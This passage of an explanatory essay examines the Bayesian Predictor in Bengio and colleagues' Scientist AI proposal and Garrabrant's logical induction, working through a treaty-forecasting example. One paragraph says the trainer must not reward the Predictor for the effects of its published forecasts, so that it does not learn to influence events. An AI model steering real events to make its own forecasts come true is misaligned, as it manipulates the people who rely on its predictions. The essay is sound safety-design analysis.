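The Scientist AI programme builds this kind of assumption into its training target. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposes a system that explains the world without pursuing goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) describes mathematically the part of the system that answers questions, called the Predictor.

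The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, which requires a prior that assigns a probability to every hypothesis before any data arrives. Each hypothesis then gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted the data. A forecast is the average of the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their updated probabilities.

Suppose there are two hypotheses about the treaty. Under the first, the governments want an agreement, so there is an 80% chance that talks resume by 2030 and a 70% chance of a signing by 2050. Under the second, they are stalling, and the chances are 30% and 10%. For simplicity, assume that the talks affect the forecast for a signing only by changing how likely each hypothesis is. The talks then resume.

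| Prior that governments want an agreement | Forecast for a signing, before | Updated probability that they want one | Forecast for a signing, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 73% | 54% |
| 10% | 16% | 23% | 24% |

One near-term event raises the forecast for 2050 by 8 or 14 points without any outcome from 2050. The update satisfies the martingale rule. With the 50% prior, the forecast would have fallen to 23% if the talks had not resumed, and the average of the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is the original 40%.

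The two rows use the same data and hypotheses, and both are coherent, but they end 30 points apart because their priors differ. More data can shrink the gap between the results. After five independent events that each favour the first hypothesis as strongly as the talks did, its probability would be 99% with the 50% prior and 94% with the 10% prior.

But data can only distinguish between hypotheses that make different predictions. The previous section described two views of the treaty, one with a constant 3% chance of signing each year and one with a chance that falls after three years. Both make the same predictions for the first three years, so no record from those years changes their relative probabilities. The forecast for 2050 then depends on the prior and on any evidence from other cases that bears on the two hypotheses.

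Bengio and colleagues want a broad, neutral prior and suggest one that favours hypotheses with short descriptions. Such a prior would probably favour a constant rate over one that falls after three years, because a constant rate takes fewer words to describe. They also require future events to follow the same causal mechanisms as some past events, so that evidence about the past applies to the future. Both choices are reasonable in physics, where the same laws hold everywhere. It is less clear how well they suit treaties, and a trainer can't settle this with coherence checks.

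### An objective with a single solution

A coherence reward is the same for every coherent forecaster. Bengio and colleagues instead require a training objective, J, that is zero only for the posterior and positive for any other set of forecasts. With such an objective, degenerate solutions such as answering 50% to everything would earn full reward only if they matched the posterior. J can distinguish the posterior from other coherent forecasts because it also depends on the prior and a fixed dataset.

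In an earlier example, a forecaster that shared the public's belief about the location of talks was coherent but wrong. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues record most sources as acts of communication. If a newspaper reports that the talks will be in Vienna, the dataset records only that the newspaper reported it. The Predictor has to give a probability to the separate, latent statement that the talks will be in Vienna. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements enter the dataset as facts.

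A second model, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that could explain a record. For any reported claim, one of these must be that the claim is true. The Predictor can then answer a question directly or by averaging over the latent statements, as in the example with two branches. Bengio and colleagues argue that true facts will usually explain the data better than a collection of unrelated assertions, since a single fact can account for many reports. This assumption about the world is weakest when many sources repeat the same mistake.

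New outcomes can become records in a larger dataset for a later training run. Within a run, the dataset stays fixed, and the trainer must not reward the Predictor for the effects of its published forecasts. This is meant to keep the Predictor from learning to influence events.

### What the proofs cover

Bengio and colleagues separate formal results from claims they support with informal arguments. One formal result covers observable statements whose truth follows from the data. With enough data and computation, the Predictor can be made to classify these statements as true, false or unknown almost as the posterior would with unlimited data. The proof requires the posterior to be the only minimum of the objective and assumes that enough computation brings the Predictor close to it.

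Latent statements, such as what a government intends, may never become observable. For these, the paper makes a weaker claim, which assumes that training converges to the posterior on the questions people ask. The data and the prior determine whether a statement's posterior probability lies between, say, 30% and 50%, so the Predictor's own answer can show whether it does, with a margin for approximation error.

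Whether a signing happens by 2050 will be observable one day, but today's data doesn't determine the answer. For this question, the theory offers only a close match to the posterior. In the two-hypothesis example, a perfectly trained Predictor would report 54% or 24%, depending on the prior. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior can be wrong if the data is insufficient or the prior is bad.

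The 2026 paper is a specification and doesn't report on a working system. It states what the objective must achieve but gives no specific formula for it, and it has no finished algorithm for turning ordinary text into the required records. It cites 2022 work by Deleu and colleagues as an early implementation. The authors don't plan to start the Predictor from a pretrained language model, though they say fine-tuning one with their objective could provide evidence about the approach. Potash tested models that hadn't received this training, so his results don't show how well it would work.

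### Logical induction

A perfect Bayesian needs to know which statements follow from which, and in mathematics this is hard to work out. A fully coherent forecaster would have to give 100% to every theorem, including those no one has proved yet. In 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a weaker standard called logical induction. Andrews relates it to his own Dutch-book penalty and describes it as the requirement that no computable trading strategy earn unbounded profits. The strategies must also be efficient, meaning they can compute each day's trades reasonably quickly.

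The forecaster publishes prices for mathematical statements every day. A share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true. A separate program searches for proofs and adds each proved statement to a growing list. We value a trader's shares under every assignment of true or false to the statements that is consistent with the list so far. A trader exploits the forecaster if its losses stay below some fixed limit under all of these assignments while its possible gains grow without limit.

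The forecaster learns which statements are true from the list of proved statements. If the list stayed empty, a trader could still profit from prices of 40% and 50% for a statement and its negation, but could not exploit prices of 40% and 60%, even if the statement were a theorem. Once a statement is on the list, its shares are worth 1. If the forecaster kept pricing proved statements at 50%, a trader could buy one share after each new proof and gain 0.5 each time, without limit.

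Proved statements also affect the prices of unproved ones. Suppose the program eventually proves every statement of some easily recognised form. If the forecaster keeps pricing these statements at 50%, a trader can buy a share in one, wait for the proof, collect the profit and buy a share in the next. The trader never risks more than 0.5 at a time, and its gains have no limit. To avoid this exploitation, the forecaster has to learn the pattern and raise its prices before the proofs arrive. Similarly, a forecaster could learn about long-range questions from short-range outcomes, if the pattern continues.

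But the standard rules out only unlimited profits. Suppose a forecaster prices its first million theorems at 50% and makes no mistakes after that. A trader who buys one share in each theorem gains 500,000 and then nothing more, so the forecaster can still meet the standard. Because the same is true of any finite number of bad prices, for any date, some forecaster meets the standard despite giving useless prices until then.

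This is a serious limitation for a question like the treaty, where someone needs a good forecast now. To apply the method to world events, the list would have to record events as they happen. A trader betting that the price of a signing by 2050 is wrong might then have to wait until the end of that year to collect, and part of its loss limit would be committed until then. A faster computer can find the same mathematical proofs sooner, but it can't make a question about 2050 resolve sooner.
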